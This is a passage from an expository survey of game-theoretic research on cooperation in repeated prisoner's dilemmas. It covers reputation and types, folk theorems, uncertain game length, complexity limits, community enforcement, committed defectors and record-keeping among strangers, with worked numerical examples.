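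Patient players cooperate with strangers only if between about 13% and 57% of those looking for a partner are patient. At 10%, good partners are too rare to be worth looking for, while at 70% they are so common that losing one hardly matters. If everyone is patient, a cheat gains 0.5 and immediately finds a new partner as good as the last. A tested partner is worth keeping because some strangers are impatient and never cooperate.

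In Ghosh and Ray's model, people can choose how much to cooperate, which gives them another way to make new relationships less attractive than old ones. Strangers cooperate only a little at first, and more once they have tested each other. A cheat who leaves an established partner must go through this unrewarding stage again.

Starting small also limits what a player can lose while she learns about her partner. In Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999), partners who are unsure of each other's motives choose how the stakes of their relationship change over time. Suppose two players can't change partners, and neither cooperates again after a defection. With δ, b and ℓ as before and full stakes from the start, a patient player should cooperate in round one if the chance that her partner is also patient is at least 10.5%. If all first-round payoffs are a tenth as large, a chance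 of about 1.1% is enough.

A cheat who looks a little way ahead can defeat this plan by cooperating while the stakes are low and defecting when they rise. Suppose an impatient player values the next round a quarter as much as the present one. Defecting now on a patient partner earns her 1.5 times the present stakes. Waiting one round is worth the present stakes plus 0.375 times the next round's, so she defects at once only if the stakes rise by no more than a third. Stakes that start at a tenth of the normal level would need eight such increases to reach it.

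The slow increase in stakes is hard to maintain. If only patient players cooperate in round one, two players who both do so know they can trust each other and would gain by going straight to full stakes. But if impatient players expected this, they would cooperate in round one too. Watson therefore examines which schedules of increasing stakes can survive when partners are free to renegotiate.

### Waiting for the other player to start

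Patient players may fail to cooperate because each is waiting for the other to take the first risk. In *Signaling and tacit collusion in an infinitely repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Harrington and Zhao (2012) have in mind two firms that would both gain from higher prices but can't discuss them. A firm cooperates by raising its price, but it loses customers if it does so alone. Harrington and Zhao cite evidence from Quebec that a petrol station can lose 35% to 50% of a day's sales by charging two cents a litre more for a few hours.

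Each player is either patient or impatient, and impatient players always defect. Two patient players who knew each other's type could cooperate for as long as the game lasted. A patient player therefore wants the other to know her type, whereas Kreps and colleagues' selfish players want to hide theirs. But if she cooperates first and the other player defects in that round, she loses ℓ, while the other earns b and can start cooperating afterwards.

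In the equilibrium that Harrington and Zhao study, both players defect until at least one of them cooperates. If only one does, she cooperates again in the next round, and a patient partner then cooperates too. If he defects again, she concludes that he is impatient and stops cooperating.

In one of their examples, b is 2, ℓ is 1 and δ is 0.8. Suppose a patient player thinks that her partner will never make the first move. If he is patient, cooperating costs her 1 now and brings her 4 later. If he is impatient, it costs her 1 now and 0.8 in the next round. When α is the probability that he is patient, cooperating is worth

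3α − 1.8(1 − α),

which is positive if α is above 0.375. Above that level, she would start if she were sure that a patient partner wouldn't. But if she were sure that a patient partner would start now, she would wait. In equilibrium, patient players therefore cooperate at random, with a probability that depends on α.

Each round without cooperation lowers α, because only a patient partner could have cooperated by now. The next table follows two players who are both patient, starting from a prior of 50%.

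| Round | Belief that the partner is patient | Chance that a patient player cooperates | Chance that two patient players still haven't started after this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 8.4% | 84% |
| 5 | 43% | 4.3% | 52% |
| 10 | 39% | 1.6% | 41% |
| 20 | 38% | 0.2% | 36% |

The belief approaches 37.5% but never reaches it, so patient players always have some chance of cooperating. But that chance shrinks so quickly that 36% of patient pairs never start cooperating.

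The risk of loss causes this failure. If ℓ were 0 and b and δ were unchanged, a patient player would cooperate with a probability of about 34% in every round, however pessimistic she had become, and two patient players would almost certainly start cooperating eventually. In an example where ℓ is again 0 but the firms share the profits of cooperation unevenly, the firm with the larger share is less likely to go first. With a split of 70 to 30 and δ = 0.8, it raises its price about 21% of the time, and its rival about 49%. The rival has to be more willing to start because otherwise the firm with the larger share would not be willing to wait.

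These delays depend on which equilibrium the players are in. With the same payoffs and a prior of at least 25%, all patient players cooperate in round one in another equilibrium, so two patient players always establish cooperation. There is also an equilibrium in which nobody ever cooperates. Harrington and Zhao choose the equilibrium with delay because cooperation often takes time to develop in real markets and in experiments. Uncertainty about patience can explain why two willing partners never start cooperating, but it doesn't make that outcome inevitable.

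### Experiments with exit and choice

If sorting matters, people should cooperate more when they can choose whom to play with, or for how long. Esther Hauk and Rosemarie Nagel tested the first possibility in *Choice of Partners in Multiple Two-Person Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2001). Some of their subjects had to play a repeated game with every partner, while others could stay out and take a sure payoff. Pairs who chose to play cooperated more often than pairs who had no choice. The option to stay out removes some defectors from the game, but it also lets players punish a partner by refusing to play, so the comparison doesn't separate sorting from deterrence.

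Frédéric Schneider and Roberto Weber came closer to isolating the effect of sorting in *Long-Term Commitment and Cooperation* (2013). Their subjects played a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds, and in some conditions could choose how long to stay with a partner. Conditional cooperators were more likely than uncooperative people to choose a long relationship. Longer relationships produced more cooperation even when the experimenters imposed them, but cooperation was higher still when the players chose them, reaching 98% in one condition. The length of the game can't explain that difference, and choosing a long relationship seems to have marked people as likely cooperators, probably because a defector gains little from many rounds with a partner who retaliates.

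Selfish players can respond by posing as good partners. Kenju Kamei and Louis Putterman studied this in *Play It Again* (2015), using games in which players decide how much to contribute to a joint account. The players could choose partners, and they played several games of known length, so they could learn the benefits of a good reputation. The six treatments differed in the gains from cooperation and in what players knew about each other's past. When the gains were large and the information was good, players did more to build their reputations from one game to the next. Choosing partners by their past conduct thus gave selfish people a reason to cooperate, but it also made their early cooperation a less reliable guide to what they would do in the last round.

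## The view that the assumed types decide the outcome

In a long game of known length, strategic players defect throughout if they suspect that their partner always cooperates, but cooperate for most of the game if they suspect that their partner plays tit-for-tat. This difference can arise even when the two suspicions are equally slight. Sceptics conclude that the outcome depends on which type the theorist assumes, and that uncertainty alone explains little.

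Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved the theorem behind this view in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. It shows that a theorist who is free to choose the type can obtain almost any outcome in a long finite game, however unlikely the type is.

### A type for almost any outcome

The theorem starts from a target, a pair of average payoffs that the players could reach by some sequence of moves. The target must give each player more than the lowest payoff the other can impose, which is 0 in the prisoner's dilemma because a player can always defect. Fudenberg and Maskin construct a type for any such target and any prior π above zero. If each player is of that type with probability π and strategic otherwise, a long enough game has a sequential equilibrium with average payoffs very close to the target.

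In the prisoner's dilemma, the assumed type can simply follow a fixed plan as long as both players have kept to it, and defect forever once either player deviates. Strategic players also keep to the plan until near the end of the game. If one player deviates, the other concludes that their partner is strategic, and both defect for the rest of the game.

Suppose n rounds remain and the plan pays a player v in every round. If she departs from it, she earns at most b now and nothing later. If she keeps to it, she earns nv against a committed partner and loses at most ℓ against a strategic one. Keeping to the plan is therefore at least as good when

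πnv − (1 − π)ℓ ≥ b.

Steady cooperation gives v = 1, so with b = 1.5, ℓ = 1 and π = 0.1, neither player departs from the plan while at least 24 rounds remain.

The same method supports much less appealing outcomes. In one example, the plan repeats every three rounds. Row and Column both cooperate in the first two, and in the third Row defects while Column cooperates. Row averages about 1.17 per round and Column one third. A committed Row insists on exploiting Column every third round, and a committed Column accepts this but nothing worse.

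Column has most reason to abandon the plan in the round just before Row is due to exploit him. If 74 rounds remain at that point, defecting earns him 1.5 and then nothing. Continuing earns him 24 over the rest of the game if Row is committed, and loses him at most 1 if she is strategic. With π = 0.1, continuing is worth at least 2.4 − 0.9 = 1.5, so he continues. Row has less reason to depart, since she earns at least 1 in every round of the plan. In a game of 1,000 rounds, two strategic players can therefore repeat this cycle for more than 900 rounds, during which Row earns three and a half times as much as Column. A type that cooperates only in every tenth round would support an outcome barely better than permanent defection.

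The prisoner's dilemma is an easy case because the harshest punishment, defection, is also what strategic players choose in a single round. In some other games, punishing a partner requires an action that no strategic player would choose in a single round. For two-player games of this kind, Fudenberg and Maskin divide play into three stretches. In the first, both players answer any departure from the plan with a fixed number of rounds of punishment and then return to the plan. In the third, the committed type punishes a partner who departed from the plan during the second. The last two stretches have a fixed length, so the first makes up most of a long game.

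This version requires an odd belief: if one player departs from the plan in the middle stretch, the other must conclude that this player is the committed type. David Kreps objected that strategic players have more reason to depart, so the opposite conclusion seems more natural. Fudenberg and Maskin replied by letting the committed type make occasional random moves in that stretch, so that the belief follows from Bayes' rule. Kreps's objection does not apply to the simple version for the prisoner's dilemma, in which a departure shows that the player is strategic.

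### Whether the theory still predicts anything

A theory that can support steady cooperation, regular exploitation or near-permanent defection, depending on the types it assumes, predicts none of them unless the types are chosen independently of the outcome. A researcher who chooses the type after seeing how people played can explain almost any long game. Looking for the type directly may be inconclusive, because the type can be very rare. If one person in a hundred is committed to some plan, an experiment with 40 subjects has about a two-in-three chance of including no such person.

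Fudenberg and Maskin accept that the equilibria depend on the form of irrationality a theorist assumes, but they suggest using this dependence to judge an equilibrium by the plausibility of the type it needs. A tit-for-tat player is more plausible than one who accepts exploitation in every third round and no more often, because tit-for-tat is simple and had already won Axelrod's tournaments when Kreps and colleagues built a model around it. The tournaments show that the rule occurs to people and can do well, but not how many people would stick to it when playing for money.

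The two theorems also differ in what they claim. Kreps and colleagues assume a particular type and prove that every sequential equilibrium then has cooperation in all but a limited number of rounds. Anyone with independent evidence of a tit-for-tat type, and of no other, could therefore predict cooperation in most rounds of a long game. Fudenberg and Maskin instead choose an outcome and then look for a type and one equilibrium that produce it.

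The evidence might point to several types at once. If Row could be committed either to tit-for-tat or to the three-round cycle, we can't determine from either theorem which one a strategic Row would imitate. She would earn more from the cycle if Column went along with it.

The theorist has less freedom in short games. The construction above needs 249 remaining rounds to guarantee steady cooperation at π = 0.01, and 24 at π = 0.1. Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem therefore doesn't show that a rare type could explain any result of a ten-round experiment.

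### Rational reasons for following any plan

Weinstein and Yildiz make it difficult for a defender of the reputation theory to exclude strange types as irrational. They replace the player bound to tit-for-tat with a rational player who is free to make any move but is unsure of his own payoffs. The same can be done for every other plan, including the three-round cycle.

The replacement player's payoff in each round has two parts. The larger part depends on whether his partner makes a certain rewarding move. The smaller part depends on whether he makes the move that suits him, and at first he doesn't know which move that is. He believes his partner will reward him in the last round if he follows the plan up to the next-to-last round. No reward can follow the last round, but by then he has learned from his partner's moves which move suits him, and it is the one the plan prescribes.

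The replacement player holds these beliefs only about some very rare partners. Suppose Column thinks there is a 10% chance that Row is a replacement player of this kind. Weinstein and Yildiz's method allows a model in which both players are strategic with probability 89.9%, and the rare cases on which the replacement player's reasoning depends have a total probability of about 0.1%. The replacement player is then at least 98.9% sure that nothing he does will affect his payoff, and he plans for the remaining 1% or so.

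Weinstein and Yildiz add that an experimenter who sees only people's moves could hardly tell this model from one in which players are bound to a rule, so observed play can't show whether the committed types are irrational. The result requires players to consider payoffs quite different from the dilemma's possible. A sceptic can reasonably ask why they should, and why they should consider these payoffs rather than others.

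### Doubt about when the game ends

Backward induction also fails if players are slightly unsure how long the game is. In *Cooperation in Repeated Games when the Number of Stages is Not Commonly Known*, Neyman (1999) makes this doubt small in several ways at once. The players always know the number of rounds to within a fixed margin (a single round in an earlier version of the paper), and they almost always know it exactly. When they do, each also knows that the other knows it, and so on through a number of layers equal to a small fraction of the number of rounds. Backward induction needs another layer for each round it moves back, so it runs out of layers long before it reaches the first round.

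Neyman proves that when there is doubt about the game's length, players can cooperate in equilibrium, but they can also come close to any other outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the other can force on them. Row can still exploit Column every third round, so replacing doubt about types with doubt about length doesn't answer the sceptics' objection.

Salmi (2024), in *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, gives a more familiar source of such doubt. Each of two partners knows when they will leave but not when the other will, and the game ends when either leaves. In Salmi's game, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by the same amount whatever the partner does, so ℓ equals b − 1. Each player stays for another round with probability δ, independently of the other, so the game continues with probability δ².

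Consider a player in her next-to-last round. Defecting gains her b − 1 now. If she cooperates, her partner will cooperate in her last round unless it is his last too, and she can then exploit him for b. He stays long enough with probability δ², so cooperating is at least as good when

δ² ≥ (b − 1)/b.

This is the same threshold as in an open-ended game where nobody knows when the end will come.

Cooperation is harder to sustain if the partners may be leaving for the same reason. Let α be the probability that they leave at the same time. The strategy of cooperating until one's last round, unless the partner defects first, works for some δ only if α is below 1/(2b − 1), which is one half when b = 1.5. If α is higher, a player near her last round thinks her partner is probably about to defect anyway.

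Salmi finds another equilibrium that exists for almost any α below 1 if the game is likely to last long enough. The players cooperate for a long time, then begin to defect at random as their own departure approaches. A partner's continued cooperation is therefore evidence that he will stay longer. This builds a kind of reputation, but the model contains no cooperative type, because everyone would defect from the start if the leaving dates were public.

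*Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012) tested a similar idea by giving two players different signals about the length of the game. One signal was the true number of rounds, and the other was five fewer. A player who was told 20 didn't know whether the game would last 20 rounds (and the partner had been told 15) or 25 rounds (and the partner had been told 25). Mutual defection is an equilibrium, and so is cooperation until the second-last round. Many players cooperated, but because both outcomes are possible in theory, this doesn't show that doubt about the end caused them to cooperate.

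### Limits on complexity

Players may also be unable to carry out complicated plans. In *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, Neyman represents a plan as a machine with a limited number of states. Each state specifies a move, and the partner's move determines the next state. Tit-for-tat needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. To cooperate with a cooperative partner for 99 rounds and defect in the hundredth, a player must count the rounds, which takes about 100 states. If neither player can count that far, neither can plan the last-round defection that backward induction starts from.

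Cooperation remains possible even when the machines can count to the end of the game many times over, so inability to count is not the whole explanation. Neyman proved in 1985 that for any whole number k, if the number of rounds T is large enough and both machines have between T^(1/k) and T^k states, some equilibrium has payoffs within 1/k of those from mutual cooperation. Once the number of states grows exponentially with T, the players have the same equilibria as players with no limits, and they always defect.

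Limited complexity also permits a wide range of outcomes. If the machines grow with the length of the game, but the larger one stays far smaller than an exponential function of either the game's length or the other machine's size, the possible average payoffs approach those of an open-ended game between patient players. The 1982 result for tit-for-tat is unusual among these theories because it guarantees cooperation in long games, whereas uncertain length and limited complexity only allow it. To get this guarantee, a theorist has to specify which type the players suspect.

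### Games with no known end

In an open-ended game, patient strategic players can cooperate even when they know each other's types. But Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, showed that equilibrium also allows almost any other behavior an observer might see over a finite number of rounds. If doubt about types is useful here, it must be because it rules out some of these equilibria.

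The assumed types decide the outcome in many games where one patient player meets a series of partners who each play once. Fudenberg and David Levine showed in 1989 that if the partners think she may be committed to a certain move, she can secure roughly what she would get by always making that move while they respond in their own interest. *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* (2020) explains how this rules out equilibria that give her less. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) proves that, in one class of games, she can secure this payoff however few of her past moves the partners remember. Without the committed type, the same games have equilibria in which she gets only the lowest payoff her partners can force on her.

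A player's reputation does not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because a strategic partner who plays once and moves at the same time as she does will defect whatever she is known for. The best single move for her to be known for is defection, which guarantees her a payoff of only 0.

If the partner moves first, a player may never get the chance to earn a reputation for returning cooperation, even though it would be valuable. A partner who expects her to exploit him defects. She then defects too, whether she is a conditional cooperator or strategic, so later partners learn nothing about her type. *Trust and Betrayals* (2020) accordingly notes that when players move in sequence, reputation models cannot rule out equilibria with low payoffs.

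Doubt about types accomplishes a little more when two patient players stay together. Suppose that each is a grim conditional cooperator with probability π, and that strategic players are expected to defect from the start. A strategic player who cooperates until her partner defects earns 1/(1 − δ) against a conditional cooperator and loses ℓ against a strategic partner. Defecting throughout earns her b in the first case and 0 in the second. Cooperating is better when

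π > ℓ/[ℓ + 1/(1 − δ) − b].

With b = 1.5, ℓ = 1 and δ = 0.99, a prior just above 1% is enough to rule out an equilibrium in which all strategic players defect from the first round.

In the 1982 model, a strategic Row imitates tit-for-tat because both players will defect to the end once she reveals her type. In an open-ended game, two players who know each other to be strategic can still cooperate, or settle into the cycle in which Row exploits Column every third round. Row may therefore lose nothing by revealing her type, so the argument for cooperation in a long finite game no longer works, and the players may not cooperate steadily.

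### When doubts about doubts prevent cooperation

Uncertainty can also prevent cooperation that would otherwise be possible. In *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, Cy Maor and Eilon Solan study an open-ended game in which each player knows her own patience, δ, but not her partner's. The payoffs correspond to b = 1.5 and ℓ = 0.5. Each player either follows the grim strategy or always defects. If the players knew each other's δ, both could follow the grim strategy whenever both values were at least one third.

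A player who is unsure of her partner must also believe that he will cooperate with at least the probability π given by the formula above. With these payoffs, π is 100% when δ is one third, 50% when δ is 0.5 and about 6% when δ is 0.9. A more patient player can accept a lower probability because she gains more if the partnership succeeds.

Suppose Row and Column both have a δ of 0.5, but Column thinks there is a 60% chance that Row is too impatient to cooperate. He needs a 50% chance that she will cooperate and thinks the chance is at most 40%, so he defects. Now suppose he has learned that Row is patient, but she thinks there is a 60% chance that he hasn't. She expects him to defect in that case, so she defects, even though each knows that the other is patient. If she finds out that he has learned the truth, but he thinks there is a 60% chance that she hasn't found out, he defects for the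 same reason. Further layers of doubt of this size have the same effect.

In this case, doubt at any layer prevents cooperation, although players who shared all their knowledge could have cooperated. Kreps and colleagues' story of Row's talkative friend has the same structure, but doubt at any layer kept cooperation going there because players who shared all their knowledge would have defected.

Maor and Solan reduce the conditions for cooperation to a few, replacing a seemingly endless list that covers each player's patience, beliefs about the other's patience, beliefs about those beliefs, and so on. A player who cooperates must have a δ of at least one third and be confident enough that her partner will cooperate. For the strategies to form an equilibrium, a player who defects must also think it likely enough that her partner will defect.

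These obstacles are smaller for very patient players. If δ were 0.9 for both Row and Column, a 60% doubt at any layer would still leave each with far more than the 6% chance of cooperation they need. Maor and Solan also give an example in which no pair of players can cooperate from the first round with grim strategies, but some can use the early rounds to signal their patience and cooperate afterwards. If the players have almost complete information about each other's patience, in either of the two senses Maor and Solan define, the prisoner's dilemma still has an equilibrium close to the one with complete information.

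## Whether more honest players mean more cooperation when partners change

If people change partners after every round, the victim of a defection can never retaliate. Other people have to punish the cheat instead, so they need a way to learn what she did and a reason to act on it. Honest players never punish, but some cooperators do so by shunning known cheats. Increasing the share of these cooperators in the population does not always raise cooperation.

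### A mark that the next partner sees

Li and Lukyanov study a very small version of this problem. Each player acts twice, first when young against an old partner and then when old against a young one, and never meets the same person again. Anyone who defects on a cooperator gets a mark, which her next partner sees. Only marks received when young matter, because old players leave after their round.

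A share π of the players cooperate only with unmarked partners. Li and Lukyanov call these players honest, but we can call them selective cooperators. Everyone else is strategic. Each strategic player privately knows her exploitation loss, ℓ, as in Lukyanov and Li's one-round model, but here she suffers no moral cost. The losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Strategic old players defect because they won't play again. A strategic young player defects against a marked partner, since only strategic players get marks. She has a real choice only when she meets an unmarked old partner, and then she cooperates if her loss is no higher than a cutoff x. This cutoff is also the share of strategic young players who cooperate with unmarked old partners.

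An unmarked record is good news about a partner. Suppose that π is 0.6 and that no strategic young player cooperates. Of 100 old players, 60 are selective cooperators and have no mark. The other 40 all defected when young. Of these, 24 did so on a selective cooperator and got a mark, while 16 met a strategic old player who defected too, so they exploited nobody. An unmarked old player is therefore a selective cooperator with probability 60/76, or 79%. In general, this probability is

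π / [π + (1 − π)(1 − π(1 − x))].

If every strategic young player cooperates, nobody has a mark and the probability is just π.

Let q = π + (1 − π)x be the chance that a young player cooperates with an unmarked old one. If a strategic young player defects on a selective cooperator, she gains b − 1 now and loses bq in old age, when nobody will cooperate with her. If her old partner is strategic, he defects, so she saves ℓ by defecting too and gets no mark.

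If no other strategic young player cooperates, q equals π. Defecting is then at least as good even against a selective cooperator when b − 1 ≥ bπ, or

π ≤ 1 − 1/b.

Up to that share, an outcome with no strategic cooperation is an equilibrium. At the other extreme, if all strategic young players cooperate, q is 1. Defecting on a selective cooperator then gains b − 1 and costs b, for a net loss of 1. Against a strategic partner, defecting saves ℓ, which is at most 1. Even the player with the highest loss cooperates if π is at least 1 − π, so full cooperation among the young is an equilibrium when

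π ≥ 1/2.

With b = 1.5, each π has only one equilibrium, and a larger share of selective cooperators increases cooperation. No strategic young player cooperates with an unmarked partner if π is at most one third. The share who cooperate is 41% at π = 0.4, 72% at 0.45, and 100% from one half upward. Li and Lukyanov prove that the equilibrium is unique whenever b is at most about 1.62.

### Two outcomes and a tipping point

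With b = 3, there is an equilibrium with no strategic cooperation for π up to 2/3, and one with full cooperation for π of 1/2 or more. Both exist when π is between 1/2 and 2/3, and a third equilibrium lies between them, with a cutoff of about 0.45 when π is 0.55 and about 0.24 when π is 0.60. The table gives the share of all young players who cooperate in each equilibrium, counting selective cooperators as well as strategic players.

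| Equilibrium | π = 0.55 | π = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| No strategic young player cooperates | 41% | 46% |
| Some strategic young players cooperate | 65% | 57% |
| All strategic young players cooperate | 100% | 100% |

In the middle row, cooperation is lower when there are more selective cooperators. But a population would not stay in that equilibrium, because it is a tipping point. Suppose young players expect 40% of strategic young players to cooperate with unmarked partners. If π is 0.55, only 35% find cooperating worthwhile. If players then expect 35%, only 22% cooperate, and after that none do. If π is 0.60, the same initial expectation leads 66% to cooperate, and then everyone does.

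The tipping point falls because selective cooperators provide some of the reward for an unmarked record in old age that strategic cooperators would otherwise have to provide. A young player deciding whether to defect is more likely to meet a selective cooperator, so fewer strategic players need to cooperate to make cooperation worthwhile for others. Above π = 2/3, full cooperation is the only equilibrium.

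More cooperation does not mean higher payoffs in this example. With b = 3 and losses of at most 1, a pair earns at least 2 in total when one player exploits the other, which is no less than when both cooperate.

The result also depends on the cooperators' willingness to punish. Suppose we replace them with honest players, who cooperate even with marked partners. If 60% of players are honest, a strategic player gains 2 immediately by defecting on an honest old partner. The mark can lose her only the cooperation of strategic young partners, worth at most 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so she defects. If fewer than a third of players were honest, she could lose more than 2 from a mark, but strategic players would meet honest old partners so rarely that few would risk cooperating. Without their cooperation, a mark would do little harm. With b = 3, no share of honest players makes strategic players cooperate.

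### Erased marks and worst cases

If a mark disappears before the next round with probability ρ, players lose less by defecting. An unmarked record also becomes less informative, because more of the strategic old players have one. With b = 1.5 and π = 0.45, a 10% chance of erasure reduces the share of strategic young players who cooperate with unmarked partners from 72% to 48%.

Where there is a tipping point, erasure raises it. With b = 3 and π = 0.6, a 5% chance of erasure raises the cutoff at the tipping point from 0.24 to 0.42. Full cooperation requires

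π(1 − bρ) ≥ 1 − π,

so it is impossible here if ρ is above one ninth, and then no strategic player cooperates. Li and Lukyanov show that certain erasure always has this effect, whatever b and π are. Impatience also weakens cooperation, because the reward for an unmarked record comes later.

Li and Lukyanov also consider a cautious player who judges each move by the worst type of partner she could be facing. Defecting earns her b now if her partner is a selective cooperator, or bq later if he is strategic, so the worst she can get by defecting is bq. Cooperating with a strategic partner earns her bq − ℓ. She therefore defects whenever ℓ is above zero, even if 99% of players are selective cooperators, because this rule ignores how likely each type is. Few people would be that cautious about a 1% risk, but the main result does depend on players weighing probabilities.

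### Punishment that spreads through a community

Strangers can punish defection even without marks. In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), Michihiro Kandori studied communities whose members meet at random. As Pei (2023) explains in *Lecture 16*, players in the simplest version see only what happens in their own rounds and do not know who their partners are. Each player cooperates until she sees a defection or defects herself, and from then on she defects against everyone. A player who cheats one stranger starts a chain of defections that eventually reaches her.

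In a community of four, a player who defects in round one turns her partner into a defector. In round two, there is a one-in-three chance that these two meet each other. Otherwise each of them meets one of the remaining two players, and from round three onward nobody cooperates. If another round follows with probability δ, the first defector earns

b(3 + δ)/(3 − δ)

on average, compared with 1/(1 − δ) if she had cooperated throughout. With b = 1.5 and ℓ = 1, cooperating is better when δ is above about 0.54. For a fixed pair, one third was enough. The punishment takes longer to arrive in a community, and she can exploit someone else before it does.

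In a large community, the victim of a single defection may prefer not to punish, because he thinks almost everyone else still cooperates. He could slow the collapse by cooperating instead of speeding it up by defecting. Kandori's solution requires ℓ to be so large that he won't risk cooperating with another defector. The necessary ℓ becomes implausibly large as the community grows. The solution also lets one mistaken defection end cooperation for good.

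Glenn Ellison improved on this in 1994 by adding occasional amnesties. After each round, a public random draw determines whether everyone starts cooperating again. The chance of an amnesty is set just high enough that a player who has seen no defection is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Once someone has defected, one more defector makes less difference, because the defections would have reached many of the same people anyway. A player who has seen a defection therefore has less reason to cooperate, and defects. Ellison showed that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation this way for any b and ℓ, even without the public draw. With amnesties, cooperation also survives rare, independent mistakes.

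### Committed defectors in a large population

Amnesties don't solve the problem if some people always defect, because those people start the chain again. Ellison noted that a single such player would defeat Kandori's strategy. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, prove a much more general result. Suppose each player has some fixed, independent probability of being a committed defector, and players cannot tell who their partners are. As the population grows, strategic players almost always defect in every equilibrium, however patient they are.

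The proof compares a strategic player with a committed defector. If she copied him for the whole game, everyone else would face one more defector. In a large population, the number of defectors varies so much by chance that one more hardly changes how others behave. She could therefore earn almost as much as he does, so her equilibrium payoff cannot be much lower than his. Since he earns more than she does in every round in which she cooperates, she must rarely cooperate.

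The size of the effect depends on Δ, which measures how much one extra defector changes the odds of different numbers of defectors. When types are independent, Δ is the probability of the most likely number of defectors among the other players. With b = 1.5 and ℓ = 1, strategic players can cooperate in at most a fraction of about 6Δ of rounds, with later rounds weighted less if players are impatient. If each player has a 10% chance of being a committed defector, this limit is about 25% in a population of 1,000, 2.5% in a population of 100,000 and 0.8% in a population of a million.

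The theorem limits cooperation substantially only when the expected number of defectors is fairly large, but they can be a tiny share of the population. If there are 100 defectors on average, strategic players can cooperate in at most about 24% of rounds, even in a population of a million, where defectors make up only 0.01%. With one expected defector, Δ is about 0.37, and the limit doesn't restrict cooperation at these payoffs.

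The result also depends on uncertainty about how many defectors there are. If everyone knew that the number was even, a strategic player who copied the defectors would make it odd, and others might be able to detect this. Sugaya and Wolitzky regard that case as artificial. Their result does not rule out cooperation when defectors are few or when their number is known. Dilmé (2016), in *Helping Behavior in Large Societies*, constructs equilibria in which people keep helping strangers even though some members of the society never help.

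Adding honest players doesn't lead strategic players to cooperate. Sugaya and Wolitzky extend the theorem to populations with several committed types, and strategic players still almost always defect if the number of committed defectors is uncertain enough. In a large population with 90% honest players and 1% committed defectors, the remaining 9% would still cooperate very little. Total cooperation would be high, but nearly all of it would come from the honest players.

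### Knowing who the partner is

The theorem no longer applies to the prisoner's dilemma if players recognise their partners. Each player can then treat meetings with each partner as a separate repeated game, cooperating until that partner defects. Players stop cooperating with committed defectors without changing how they treat anyone else. But in a large population, two people rarely meet again, so this works only if players expect to play for much longer than it takes to meet everyone. In a population of a million, they would have to expect many millions of rounds.

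Talking can make up for this. *Lecture 17* (Pei, 2023) describes a later result by Sugaya and Wolitzky in which players know their partners' identities and can exchange messages with no direct loss of payoff. To cooperate, players then need to expect a number of rounds that is large compared with the logarithm of the population, which is only about 14 for a million people. They need the messages because some players are committed defectors. Otherwise, news of a defection could spread quickly enough through actions alone.

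Recognition is not enough to sustain cooperation in every large game. *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) shows that voluntary contributions to a public good collapse in large populations if some people never contribute and never contributing guarantees more than the population's average payoff. This holds even if others can direct rewards at particular individuals.

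### What a record must contain

A record lets players treat a partner according to his past even if they have never met him. Kandori showed that communities can reach any mutually beneficial outcome if each member has a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that changes according to fixed rules. In *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021) ask how much information a record must contain when the population is too large for contagion to work, newcomers keep replacing those who leave, and records occasionally have errors.

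They find that a record of each player's own moves and her partners' moves is enough to sustain cooperation. A player keeps her good standing as long as her record shows only rounds in which both players cooperated or both defected. Players in good standing cooperate with each other and defect on everyone else. Punishing someone in bad standing doesn't hurt a player's own standing, because both players defect. If lifetimes are long and errors are rare, a refined version of this rule produces nearly complete cooperation for any prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Li and Lukyanov's mark doesn't penalize punishing defectors either, because a player gets it only for defecting on a cooperator.

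If the record shows only a player's own moves, people can't tell whether she defected to cheat or to punish. A recorded defection then costs her the same in future rounds whatever her partner did. To make her cooperate with a cooperator, this cost must be greater than b − 1. To make her defect on a defector, it must be less than ℓ. Both are possible only if

b − 1 < ℓ.

If this condition fails, the only equilibrium in which every player strictly prefers her prescribed move is for everyone always to defect.

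Clark and colleagues also require that two partners never settle for one pair of moves when another stable pair is better for both. Nearly complete cooperation is then possible if, in addition, b is below 2 or ℓ is above b(b − 1). Otherwise nobody cooperates. With b = 1.5, an ℓ just above 0.5 is enough, but with b = 3, ℓ must be above 6.

When b is 2 or more, cooperation with such records requires some players to cooperate even with partners they know will defect. Clark and colleagues call these players supercooperators. They are strategic players whose records show so many defections that after one more, no one would cooperate with them again. They accept exploitation to avoid that, which leaves fewer people with permanently bad records and more partners for others to cooperate with. But supercooperators must make up less than 1/b of the population. If there were more, a newcomer who defected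 all her life could exploit them often enough to earn more than the 1 per round she could get from steady mutual cooperation.

A simpler record just counts a player's defections. In Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, two players cooperate only if both counts are below a set limit. Errors slowly add defections to everyone's count, so some long-lived players always end up above the limit. Let μ be the share below it. A player who is one defection short of the limit can expect to meet μ/(1 − μ) cooperators before she meets a defector. If this number is greater than ℓ, she would rather let a defector exploit her than punish him and lose her good record. The rule therefore works only if

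μ ≤ ℓ/(1 + ℓ).

With b = 1.5 and ℓ = 2.5, at most about 71% of players can be below the limit when lifetimes are long and errors are rare, so both players cooperate in at most 51% of meetings. If more players cooperated, good records would become too valuable for anyone to risk by punishing. The rule also requires μ > b − 1, or newcomers would gain by cheating.

Committed defectors do less damage to cooperation when players can see some of each other's past behavior. *Observations on Cooperation* shows that a small share of committed types undermines earlier explanations of cooperation among strangers, but a different combination of strategies can sustain cooperation. As Clark and colleagues describe the result, a small share of players who always defect helps make cooperation stable if players are very patient and ℓ is greater than b − 1.

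### Players who erase their own records

In Li and Lukyanov's model, marks disappear at random, but people often have some control over whether theirs do. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2024) mentions restaurants that bribe customers to remove bad reviews. He also cites a finding that only 0.07% of eBay reviews were negative, although a survey found that far more buyers were dissatisfied.

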